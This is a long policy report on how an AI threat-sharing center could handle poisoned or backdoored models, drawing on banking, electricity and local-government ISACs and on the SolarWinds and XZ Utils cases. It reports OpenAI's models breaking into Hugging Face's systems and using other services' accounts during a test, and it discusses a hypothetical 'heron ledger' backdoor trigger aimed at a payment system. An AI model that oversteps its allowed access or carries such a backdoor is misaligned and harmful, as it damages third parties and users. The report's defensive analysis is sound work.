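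On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that work on the center was continuing but that there was no timeline. He said a memo with "a couple of different options" for setting it up was circulating among the agencies. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen calls the memo "pre-decisional", so after six months officials had not yet chosen a design. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, and to get the center right so that the industry wouldn't later feel it needed a parallel one. The industry already had the Forum, whose agreement was almost a year old.

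President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI security, on June 2, and the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, described it at the hearing two days later. The order directs the Treasury, Homeland Security and War departments to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to frontier models. It also directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, obtain security tools. As Ogles described it, the order deals with what models can do to other systems. It would not give a company a new place to report tampering with its own model, although early access might let government testers find a backdoor themselves.

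Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected at the hearing that nothing in the order stops the government from hoarding the flaws it finds and exploiting them. Backdoor reports raise the same worry, because an intelligence agency or any other attacker could use a working trigger against the model's users. A developer may therefore hesitate to report one before it has a fix.

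In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Designation would give the AI sector the free services and tailored intelligence that the 16 existing sectors receive. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

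On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The Action Plan had given Homeland Security a similar job, at least for security warnings. But *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later officials were still leaving CISA out of their public discussions of the task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could therefore have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA may have a role behind the scenes, but its officials had been the ones explaining the AI-ISAC in public. By early December the government had apparently announced neither the center's launch nor a decision to drop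 it.

### Four designs for a center

The competing proposals would put different people in the room.

| Design | Who would take part | Would it receive a poisoning report? | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC in the Action Plan | Infrastructure companies that use AI, with Homeland Security in the lead | Probably, if a user noticed the problem | Frontier developers, on one reading of the plan; hosting sites |
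| AI-ISAC proposed by Banerjee and Aarne | Five frontier developers, four cloud operators and four security agencies | Yes, this is one of its purposes | Business users, hosting sites, most open-weight developers, non-US companies |
| Existing ISACs, favored by IT-ISAC | Each center's current members | Possibly, as one threat among many | Developers and hosting sites that belong to no ISAC |
| Fusion center proposed by Hersman | The US government and American frontier developers | Perhaps, but its main subject is misuse | Business users, hosting sites, non-US companies |

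It is unclear who could join a center under the first design, because the plan names the sectors that should benefit but not the members. Banerjee and Aarne read it as a center only for infrastructure sectors that use AI, because the plan describes sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government, including about vulnerabilities in models.

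Banerjee and Aarne want the members to include the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the cloud operators Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would send in incident reports and details of new attacks. In return, the agencies would tell them who was behind an attack, warn them of operations in progress, and share unpublished flaws in software the companies use. Banerjee and Aarne also want an explicit legal safe harbor for reports of data poisoning, because they doubt existing protections cover such reports.

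Suppose the coding assistant's developer finds both the trigger and the poisoned pages. In Banerjee and Aarne's center, the other large developers could search their training data for those pages the same day. The company with the payment system wouldn't be a member, so it would have to rely on the developer to tell it. In a center for AI users, that company might hear quickly, but the developer wouldn't be a member, so somebody would have to bring the warning in from outside.

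Each group could make up for the other's weaknesses, so linking them would be better than choosing one. A developers' body could confirm a report, remove any trade secrets, and pass it to the sector ISACs, which already know how to reach banks and hospitals. The Forum might serve as the developers' body if its members agreed to share warnings with outsiders.

IT-ISAC opposes a new center, arguing that AI is only one of an attacker's tools and that nobody sets up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. This argument works well for AI-written phishing emails, which a bank can handle like any others. It works less well for poisoned models, where the AI system is the target and much of the evidence belongs to its developer. IT-ISAC also argues that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats through existing ISACs. That is a fair reason not to wait for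 the AI-ISAC, whatever its design.

Meserole, too, would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, and expects this to be faster. The Forum has a stake in that approach, but the AI-ISAC's first 16 months support the point about speed. Meserole also wants clearer guidance on what companies may legally share with the government and when the government may have to disclose it.

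*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion center, where government and industry would combine what they know about threats. Hersman mainly worries that hostile states and others could use frontier models to cause serious harm, particularly with biological weapons. Such a center would need highly classified intelligence about what those actors want. It might be interested in a backdoor planted by a foreign intelligence service, but probably not in a web page poisoned by a hobbyist.

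Hersman also describes why companies might be wary. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take down two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. Access returned on June 30. Hersman thinks the episode left little trust between the two sides and that closer, more routine contact would restore it. A developer could instead conclude that telling the government about a weakness can get its product taken down for more than two weeks.

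### Who is missing

None of the four designs names hosting sites such as Hugging Face as members, although these sites hold the upload records and can take down poisoned models. IT-ISAC serves the technology industry, so it might admit a hosting site, but Banerjee and Aarne's list doesn't include any.

Open-weight developers are little better off. Meta appears on Banerjee and Aarne's list and belongs to the Forum, but smaller companies that publish their weights do neither. Banerjee and Aarne focus on frontier systems partly to spare smaller developers the cost of security requirements. That is a sensible reason not to impose an audit on a small company, but a weaker reason to withhold a warning from it, since the same web pages may poison both small and large models.

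Non-US companies have the fewest options. In the one real-world case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, someone planted text for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A center built on any of the American designs would probably not admit DeepSeek. The reasons to keep a Chinese company out of meetings with the NSA are obvious, and Ogles's committee was already investigating the spread of Chinese models. But Western companies use those models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. If somebody found a backdoor in GLM-5.2, both Hugging Face and the model's developer would need to know. A center can warn companies that it would never admit as members, provided that its rules let the sender approve a public version of the warning.

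### Who told whom about the Hugging Face intrusion

That break-in is one example of how AI companies tell each other about security incidents. During an internal test, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, so this wasn't a poisoning case, but the two companies had to make the same decisions about whom to tell as they would in one.

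The public record gives this sequence:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face published a notice of the intrusion and announced that it had told law enforcement. It promised to contact affected parties directly and wrote that it didn't know which model the attacker had used.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It was by then working with Hugging Face on the investigation, and it had told a software vendor about a flaw that the models had found.
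- **July 28:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It was notifying service owners directly.
- **August 5:** OpenAI presented a detailed timeline at a security conference.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams connected. But Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face published its notice. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports from OpenAI's conference talk that OpenAI, after its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack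 when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the intruder had used them.

These accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI could have noticed strange behavior on its own network without realizing where it had led. The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days between the two public statements. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) gives ten days in its headline, apparently counting from the weekend of the attack, when OpenAI may not have known it had anything to tell. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack and that other AI executives were demanding more details.

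In their public statements, neither company mentions telling an ISAC, the Frontier Model Forum or CISA, though they may have done so privately. The routes they described were the police, blog posts and direct contact with whoever seemed to be affected. OpenAI belonged to the Forum and Hugging Face didn't, so under the Forum's rules, even a prompt warning to members wouldn't have reached Hugging Face, the victim.

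A shared channel might have saved several days. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs but couldn't identify the model behind the activity, while OpenAI had the records to check whether the activity was its own. If Hugging Face had sent the indicators to the major developers, OpenAI could have searched for a match. Hugging Face could also have published them, but its July 16 notice didn't list any.

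Direct contact eventually worked because the people to contact could be identified. Hugging Face knew whose systems it was defending, and OpenAI could trace the other accounts its models had used. A developer that finds poisoned pages in its training data usually can't trace the other companies that collected those pages, so it needs a way to warn them without knowing who they are.

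## What sharing centers did in finance, energy and other sectors

Sharing centers in other industries have had more than 20 years to show how much their warnings help, but most of the figures they publish are measures of activity, such as members, alerts and event attendance. When they describe an attack that a warning stopped or a loss it prevented, they usually give a single example.

The table compares the two for four centers. It draws on FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026); the Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review*, which covers the MS-ISAC; the electricity sector's E-ISAC *Information Sharing Guide* (2026); and IT-ISAC's *The Value of an Industry Information Sharing Forum*.

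| Center | Activity | Closest thing to a result |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | About 68,000 attendances at online events in 2025 | Two reports on fraudulent North Korean IT workers helped a firm spot one who had applied for 12 of its jobs |
| MS-ISAC | More than 64,000 malicious or suspicious incidents escalated in 2025 | 74 cases resolved for organizations facing active threats |
| E-ISAC | Automated feeds, a 24-hour phone line, checks for exposed systems | A participant in its physical security program credits it with a significant reduction in incidents |
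| IT-ISAC | Daily and weekly reports to about 100 companies | A member concludes that a threatening email is a hoax because another organization received a similar one |

The stories are plausible. Someone who applies for 12 jobs at one bank has probably applied to others, so one bank's description of that person is useful to the rest. But the centers choose which stories to tell and don't count the alerts that helped nobody, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning helps.

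### The attacks on American banks

FS-ISAC had its best-known test in 2012 and 2013, when distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks repeatedly sent banks' websites so much traffic that customers couldn't use them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign* alleges that the campaign hit 46 companies, most of them in finance, on more than 176 days. The attacks cut off hundreds of thousands of customers and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but the attackers stole no customer data.

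Robinson explains in *Breaking protocol* that banks had traditionally kept quiet about attacks to protect their reputations and avoid a panic. Silence made little sense this time, because anyone who tried to log in could see that the site was down. "At first, they weren't talking and they got hit hard," said Al Pascual, an analyst Robinson interviewed. The banks then began to tell each other which servers the attack traffic was coming from, and chief executives joined in.

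The attack suited this kind of sharing unusually well. Arbor Networks, a security company, recorded that the attackers hit only one or two banks at a time in the first phase, so early victims could help later ones. The attackers also announced many of their attacks online in advance. SecurityWeek's *Brobot* reports that they sent the traffic from hijacked web servers without disguising the servers' internet addresses, which made it easy to filter. The government also had addresses to contribute, and Advisen's *US deepens data sharing with banks to deflect cyber threats* (2014) reports that a Homeland Security team identified 600,000 linked to DDoS attacks.

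FS-ISAC coordinated some of the exchange, but much of it took place in small private groups. In American Banker's *Security Incidents Forge A Band of Brothers*, William Nelson, then the head of FS-ISAC, says that nothing would get done on a crisis call with 400 or 500 people. The groups made mistakes at first. Some of the servers they reported weren't attacking anyone, and SecurityWeek found that people misled by a bad report were slow to trust the next one. Some groups also shared information that recipients weren't allowed to act on.

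The firm Keynote Systems found that the banks' websites responded successfully 94.86% of the time during the first wave and 97.21% during a week of the second wave in January 2013, so failures fell by almost half. SecurityWeek calls this "empirical proof" that sharing worked, in a column that argues for more sharing. Robinson reports, however, that between the waves the banks also added network capacity, rerouted traffic and used equipment that separates real customers from junk traffic, so the figures don't prove that sharing caused the improvement. SecurityWeek also says that banks in the sharing groups coped better than others, but gives no figures for the two groups.

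Sharing probably did help, since a bank that already has a list of attacking servers can block them sooner. But it didn't defeat the attackers, who kept changing their methods. SecurityWeek cites an estimate that their network of hijacked servers had tripled since the end of January. Arbor Networks recorded a few hours of attacks in July and August 2013 and none after that, perhaps because the attackers had lost interest.

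A similar case followed in 2020, when one attacker used a single method against many financial firms, threatening them with DDoS attacks unless they paid. FS-ISAC's *More than 100 Financial Services Firms Hit with DDoS Extortion Attacks* (2021) credits sharing across borders with limiting the damage, though this is the center's judgment of its own work.

Johnson (2014), in *Testimony of Doug Johnson*, told the Senate that FS-ISAC's membership had grown from under 100 to more than 4,700 before and during the bank attacks. Johnson sat on FS-ISAC's board and worked for the American Bankers Association, which had done much of the recruiting. The center now has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. If the two counts are comparable, most of its growth came more than a decade ago.

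### FS-ISAC's attempt at automation

During the bank attacks, members sent most warnings by email, so someone had to be at a desk to read each one and act on it. Mark Clancy, who ran Soltra, estimates in WatersTechnology's *DTCC Partners FS-IAC for Cybersecurity Venture* that a firm could take seven hours on average to evaluate a single threat. FS-ISAC and DTCC, a company that processes securities trades, launched Soltra in 2014 to automate the work.

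Soltra used two standards that Homeland Security had supported, STIX for describing threats and TAXII for sending those descriptions between computers. A bank could install Soltra's free software, connect to partners it trusted, and receive indicators within moments of their discovery. By late 2016, more than 2,800 organizations were using the software, according to CyberScoop's *Soltra to be shut down by financial sector partners*.

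Soltra's many users didn't produce enough income. It had begun building a central network that it could charge for, but people familiar with the effort told CyberScoop that it struggled to sell. The closure was announced on November 15, 2016, according to EclecticIQ's *Soltra winds down; what does it mean for STIX/TAXII?* (2016), a press release from another vendor. CyberScoop's *Soltra saved* reports that NC4, a security company, bought Soltra the same month and planned to charge an annual fee for the next version.

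More than 50 products used the standards by the time Soltra closed, and E-ISAC sends its automated feed in the same formats today. An AI-ISAC could use them immediately to share the web address of a poisoned page. For the rest of a report, its members would have to agree on how to record the trigger, the affected versions of the model, and the evidence that the trigger works. They would also need to decide who pays for the software, and should do so before thousands of organizations depend on it.

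### The electricity center's regulator problem

E-ISAC, the electricity sector's center, opened in 1999 and had more than 1,200 members by 2021. It belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that also enforces mandatory security standards for the grid. A utility that violates them can be fined millions of dollars.

This creates a worry that sharing a warning could reveal a utility's own violations. If hackers break in through a computer that the utility should have updated months ago, a useful warning would describe how they got in, and therefore the violation.

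NERC has tried to separate the two jobs. Its rules bar E-ISAC staff from passing on information about possible violations and bar compliance staff from asking for it, according to Utility Dive. The two groups have separate computer networks, and NERC built a wall through its Washington office to keep them apart. A spokesperson told Utility Dive that the arrangement had "worked effectively and without fail".

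A report by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, which continues the work of a commission Congress created, found that company lawyers still sometimes advise utilities to withhold information from E-ISAC. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, told Utility Dive that the lawyers' fears were overblown but agreed that the wall hadn't eased them. A lawyer who advises silence takes no blame if another utility gets hacked, so even a small risk of a fine may be reason enough to advise it.

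E-ISAC's 2026 guide still includes the question of whether sharing information will trigger enforcement. The answer describes the separation and reminds members to file any other reports the law requires, but it doesn't contain a plain "no". Information from the center can also reach the people who write the standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC had to reassure its federal regulator that passing this information on didn't breach members' confidentiality. A utility might reasonably suspect that a warning it shares could later be used to justify a new rule.

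*Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* (Vasquez, 2021) reports that only 10% of E-ISAC's members shared anything through its secure portal in 2019, and that a couple of organizations accounted for much of the total. Manny Cancel, who ran E-ISAC, gave fear of the auditors as one explanation. The other was that a utility under attack has more urgent things to do than write reports. RH-ISAC, the center for retailers and hotels, reports that 59% of its members shared intelligence in 2025. That figure may count more kinds of sharing than E-ISAC's, but the gap is large. Unlike E-ISAC, RH-ISAC is also not part of a body that can fine its members.

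Moving E-ISAC out of NERC would remove the conflict, but the Solarium group expected the center to lose key funding and relationships. A new AI-ISAC would have no existing funding or relationships to lose. If its founders want developers to describe their own mistakes, they should keep the center out of any agency that can punish those mistakes, because members' lawyers may not trust an internal separation even if the agency's own staff do.

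More reports wouldn't solve everything, because utilities also have to process them. Within a year, E-ISAC doubled the amount of information it sent out, and Cancel wondered how anyone could keep up. American Electric Power, a large utility, feeds the center's indicators into its security tools automatically, but many small utilities can't. A survey by the American Public Power Association found that many community-owned utilities lacked the resources to process the alerts they were already getting.

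### CRISP

E-ISAC also manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), in which utilities don't have to decide whether to report. A utility pays to have a device on its network that collects data about the traffic. Analysts compare the data with government intelligence and traffic from other participants. If they see something suspicious, they alert the utility and can look for the same pattern elsewhere.

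The comparison helps because a single utility may see only one odd connection to an unfamiliar server. Analysts who find the same connection at five utilities, or know from intelligence that a foreign hacking group uses the server, have much better reason to act. PNNL, the government laboratory with a leading technical role, says the participants account for more than 80% of the nation's electricity.

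That figure measures coverage, which comes mainly from big companies. Around 2020 the equipment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Vasquez, although the price later fell. Patrick Miller, a former NERC auditor, told Vasquez that utilities also hadn't always trusted where their data would go. The program monitors office networks, and in 2021 E-ISAC was still exploring how to add the separate systems that control the flow of power.

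Government audits could in principle show whether CRISP prevents attacks, but a recent one examined legal compliance instead. *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), from the department's Office of Inspector General, found that the department had met its obligations under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share threat information. Compliance with that law doesn't show how many attacks the sharing stopped.

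AI developers could copy part of the idea by searching training data instead of network traffic. Each developer could keep a searchable copy of its data and let the center send it searches automatically. When one company reported the poisoned "heron ledger" pages, the others' systems could check for them overnight and report to the center only whether they had found a match. No lawyer would need to approve a new report each time. The developers would still have to trust the center, because even a yes or no reveals something about what a developer trained on. They would also have to agree on what the center could search for.

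### State and local governments

The MS-ISAC serves organizations that often can't handle security themselves. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. So in addition to sending alerts, the MS-ISAC runs sensors that monitor members' networks, a service that blocks connections to known harmful websites, a round-the-clock operations center, and a team that helps after a break-in.

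These services make the center's record more persuasive than a count of emails would. When the blocking service stops a member's computer from contacting a harmful site, it protects the member without anyone at the town hall having to read a warning. The center's response team also helped organizations by resolving 74 cases in 2025. However, the center can't say what would have happened to those organizations without its help, and some would have hired a private firm.

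The loss of federal money cut the membership by about 70%, which gives a rough idea of how much members thought the services were worth. The Center for Internet Security spent more than $1 million a month to keep the services running for over 19,000 organizations until it could introduce fees. Twelve states then paid for every eligible public body within their borders, nearly 28,000 of them. That is more than the center's total membership, presumably because many of those bodies have never signed up.

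*A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) treats passing 5,000 paying members as proof of the center's value. That number does show that thousands of organizations, or the states that paid for them, wanted the service enough to pay for it. But a small town may leave because it has no budget, even if it finds the warnings useful. In a letter that Senate Democrats (2026) published, their leader, Charles Schumer, wrote that this was the worst possible time to weaken the center, because new AI models were making software flaws easier to find and exploit.

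In its own assessment, *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security says the change to paid membership had little effect on the quality of MS-ISAC's intelligence and improved it in some respects. This could well be true. If the members who left had mostly been receiving warnings rather than sending reports, MS-ISAC would have lost few reports. But those members would have lost protection, which wouldn't show up in the quality of the alerts.

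Local governments are also starting to rely on frontier developers' models. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security began a pilot in which local governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their own systems. If someone backdoored a model like that, the MS-ISAC would be a sensible way to reach the governments using it, provided they were still members.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

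The closest precedents for a poisoned model are two cases in which attackers hid a backdoor in software that other organizations trusted.

In the first, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code to its Orion network management software. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent the code to customers in routine updates. The compromised software affected about 18,000 customers, according to Vasquez, though the hackers broke into far fewer.

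FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack in December because it was one of the victims. Its staff noticed a second phone on an employee's account that the employee hadn't registered. They traced the intrusion to Orion and published their findings on December 13, with indicators that anyone could use. By then the backdoor had been in circulation for about nine months.

Investigators had missed an earlier chance to find the backdoor. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic in May 2020 from a server running Orion, but that neither its investigators nor SolarWinds could find the cause. One such server is weak evidence, and sharing centers exist to compare cases like this across organizations. If several organizations had compared theirs that summer, they might have noticed that all the servers ran Orion.

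E-ISAC acted quickly after the discovery. It alerted its members, held online briefings with Homeland Security, and issued technical bulletins that drew on information from Microsoft and SolarWinds. About a quarter of the companies that responded had installed the malicious update. E-ISAC sent anonymous summaries to the government, and CRISP's traffic data showed little sign that the hackers had gone further into the power sector. Most utilities would have heard about the attack anyway because FireEye's warning was public, but E-ISAC was useful because it provided a way to find out how much of the industry was exposed.

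The second case involved XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making helpful contributions to the project and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person released two versions with a backdoor partly hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

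Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing database software, noticed that these logins were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and told the security team at Debian, one of the main Linux projects. The report then went to a private mailing list for the security staff of organizations that distribute Linux. One of those organizations informed CISA, according to the message Freund posted publicly on March 29, 2024. Distributors told users to return to an older version. The backdoor had mostly reached test releases, so few important systems were running it.

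No ISAC found either backdoor. In both cases, one organization or person noticed something slightly wrong and had the skill and time to investigate it. The XZ Utils warning went first to an existing mailing list whose members could replace the software and were few enough to keep a secret for a day or two. That list is a better model for a developers' center than FS-ISAC, with its 5,000 firms. The list's members compete somewhat, but they ship much of the same code, and each can protect many users by changing it.

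A poisoned model would give investigators fewer clues. Orion's backdoor contacted outside servers and the XZ Utils backdoor slowed logins, but the "heron ledger" backdoor does neither. FireEye and Freund could also find the malicious code by taking the software apart, which doesn't work for a model's weights.

Recipients would also find it harder to check whether they were affected. A company could check for the bad Orion update in minutes by comparing a file's hash, and for the bad XZ Utils release just as quickly by looking at the version number. Similar checks for a poisoned model would help the developer's own customers, but not a second developer that had trained on the same poisoned pages.

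The XZ Utils backdoor was safer to publicize than many model backdoors would be. Only someone with the attacker's secret key could use it, so publishing a full technical description didn't let other criminals exploit it. If a phrase such as "heron ledger" triggers a model's backdoor, anyone who reads the phrase in a report can type it into the model.

### Which conditions AI developers share

Sharing seems to work best between organizations with similar systems, because a weakness in one is probably a weakness in the others. The Congressional Research Service makes this point, but adds that firms with similar products and technology are often competitors, which gives them a reason not to share. AI developers are competitors too, but at least their training data is similar, so they could warn each other about poisoned pages much as banks shared a list of attacking servers.

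The banks also had a common enemy, which named its targets and attacked them for political reasons unrelated to competition among them. AI developers have had a similar common enemy in the companies that copy their models. Poisoning may feel less like a shared threat, because an attacker who wants to get into one firm's payment system isn't targeting the rest of the industry, and the developers may never learn who did it. They would have more reason to cooperate against a state that was trying to poison all their models.

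It also helped that the banks faced attacks almost every week. They could try a filter, see within hours whether it worked, and tell the others the same day. They also quickly learned whose reports to trust. A poisoning attack needs to succeed only once, and years might pass before a center's members handled a second confirmed case, so they would have to practice with artificial ones. But a warning about poisoned data can stay useful for a long time, because the poisoned pages may still be online when another developer collects data for its next model.

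Skilled staff should be the easiest thing for frontier developers to provide. E-ISAC and the MS-ISAC employ analysts because many members can't interpret a threat alone, and FS-ISAC also draws on experts from its member firms to set its threat level. The largest AI companies could similarly lend researchers, but those researchers would need permission to test a competitor's model closely enough to reproduce a backdoor, which is a bigger request than asking a bank to share an internet address.

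Technology companies haven't always been quick to join sharing centers. In 2015 the information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, had 33 members, and Google, Apple and Facebook weren't among them, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2020 it had more than 100 and also served food companies and makers of election equipment. The food companies' own center had closed, and joining a larger one gave them access to analysts they might not have been able to support alone. Small AI developers could benefit from a similar arrangement, although they would still need specialists in AI models.

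Of the conditions that encourage sharing, AI developers most clearly lack public visibility of attacks. Banks started sharing information when their websites were down and their customers already knew. A developer that finds a backdoor in its own model will often be the only one besides the attacker that knows, and it can repair the model in the next update without telling anyone. Utilities are in a similar position when they discover a break-in that hasn't caused a blackout, and nine out of ten utilities shared nothing through the portal in 2019.

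## What studies of threat sharing have measured

Nobody appears to have shown that companies lose less to attackers because they belong to a sharing center. The most direct evidence is a 2008 study, which found that fake bank websites stayed online for days longer when the firms that knew about them didn't tell the firms hired to remove them. Other researchers have followed warnings from one security company to the next to see whether anyone acts, or checked whether shared lists are accurate, quick to appear and contain new information. The most common evidence, counts of participants and warnings, is also the weakest.

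### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Comparing break-ins at companies that join a center with break-ins at companies that don't can overstate the center's effect, because companies that pay to join probably also install updates promptly and employ more security staff. If 100 members suffered 10 break-ins in a year and 100 non-members of the same size suffered 20, the members might have suffered only 10 even without the center.

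Researchers also can't count break-ins that nobody has noticed. If members discover eight of their 10 break-ins and nonmembers discover five of their 20, the records show more break-ins among members, and sharing looks harmful. Part of a center's job is to help members notice attacks, so a good center can increase the number of break-ins they record.

The first error makes the center look more effective than it is and the second makes it look less effective, and a researcher who doesn't know the size of either can't correct for them. Sharing can also protect non-members. When a member's report gets a harmful website shut down, non-members can't visit it either, which narrows the measured difference between members and non-members even though the sharing worked. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) also describes long-term knowledge of who attacks whom as fragmented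 because structured datasets are lacking.

A center could avoid most of these problems by offering free membership by lottery and having outsiders look for break-ins in the same way among winners and losers. The MS-ISAC's funding crisis created a rough substitute for a lottery, because twelve states bought membership for every eligible public body, whether or not it was careful about security. Researchers could compare all the towns in those states with all the towns elsewhere, before and after the change. However, the states that paid may differ from the others in other ways. Researchers also couldn't use the center's own sensors to count break-ins, since towns that leave presumably lose them.

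Three studies that seem relevant give no direct evidence of whether threat sharing works. Maasberg and Liu proposed in 2015 to test ISACs against counts of breaches, but reported no result. Yang and colleagues in 2020 measured the value of security firms, which can rise without their customers becoming any safer. A third study found 35% fewer breaches among hospitals, but it examined how hospitals exchange patient records, not warnings.

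### Fake bank websites

Banks hire take-down companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's login page to collect customers' passwords. These companies estimated that they did this within hours, but the researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton had measured average site lifetimes of a few days. For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), they analyzed six months of phishing-site lists from several sources to explain the difference.

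Two of the sources were large take-down companies that gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. If company A found a site imitating a bank that had hired company B, B might never hear of it and so do nothing. Moore says in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company hired to remove them.

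Because Moore and Clayton had both lists, they could see which sites the hired company had missed and how long those sites lasted. Clayton reports the results in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Sites stayed up about five days longer when the hired company never learned of them, and two days longer on average when it learned late. He calls it a mystery that the unknown sites were removed at all, and guesses that people had complained directly to internet providers.

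The researchers then estimated the money at stake from the number of days sites stayed up, using a rough model from their earlier work in which a site that stays up longer collects more passwords and exposes more accounts. They estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That figure covers only two companies' lists, and there were several more such companies, but it counts money at risk rather than money stolen.

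The design largely avoids the problem that careful firms may be more likely to join an exchange, because no firm had joined one and the study compared sites the same companies knew about with sites they missed. But it wasn't an experiment, and the missed sites may have been better hidden, so they might have lasted longer anyway. They may also have attracted fewer victims, in which case the dollar figure is too high. The study measured the cost of not sharing, which is only an estimate of what an actual exchange would achieve.

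Moore and Clayton wanted the companies to swap their raw lists without checking them first, as Moore explains in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* Each company would then pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. This plan makes sense for phishing because a recipient can check a report by opening the page.

Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on Clayton's post that the best companies would invest in something else if they had to give their discoveries to weaker competitors. If so, the five-day figure would overstate the long-run benefit, because it assumes that companies would keep finding as many sites as before. Clayton gave the antivirus industry as a counterexample, whose companies had shared suspicious files since the early 1990s.

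### Following a warning to see who acts

To test sharing, researchers at Georgia Tech wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted them to 30 security companies (*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Each time someone ran one of the programs, it contacted a web address unique to that run. The address recorded the chain of earlier runs, so the researchers could work out which company had passed the program to which.

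Twenty of the 30 companies' submissions led to an analysis, usually within half an hour. But only 17% of the companies shared what they had extracted, and only two helped get the researchers' web addresses shut down. Four companies did much of the redistribution, so the others depended on them.

When a warning spread, somebody usually acted on it. Services that block harmful addresses often did so within a day, while the companies that register web addresses took eight to 11 days to suspend one. One antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before passing a program on, and a burst of activity at other companies followed. Galloway and colleagues found that such delays lengthened the time to a block or suspension by up to 20%. They note that companies have a commercial reason to delay, because waiting can give them something their competitors don't have.

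Companies also lost information about the web addresses the programs contacted. On average, 27 to 28 antivirus products judged a program malicious, but only about three flagged the full web address it contacted and about one flagged the domain. So a company could know that a file was malicious and still not block the address it contacted.

This experiment measures something closer to harm than a count of alerts, because it follows the warning until somebody blocks something. But the programs were harmless, so blocking them prevented no harm. Security vendors may also behave differently from the members of an ISAC. A bank, for example, doesn't sell warnings, so it has no commercial reason to withhold them, though its lawyers may delay sharing.

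### Whether shared lists are new, fast and accurate

Sharing indicators helps only if companies don't all have the same ones already. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicator lists of two leading sellers of threat intelligence and found almost no overlap between them or with four large free lists. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both sellers claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both sellers listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other.

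A small overlap between two sellers' lists seems to favor sharing, since each seller knows so much that the other doesn't, but it may also mean that both know very little. Suppose companies A and B each list 1,000 indicators and have 30 in common. If each had drawn its list at random from all the indicators the attackers use, B would have found about 3% of the total, just as it found 3% of A's list. The attackers would then be using about 33,000 indicators, and the two lists together would cover only about 6% of them.

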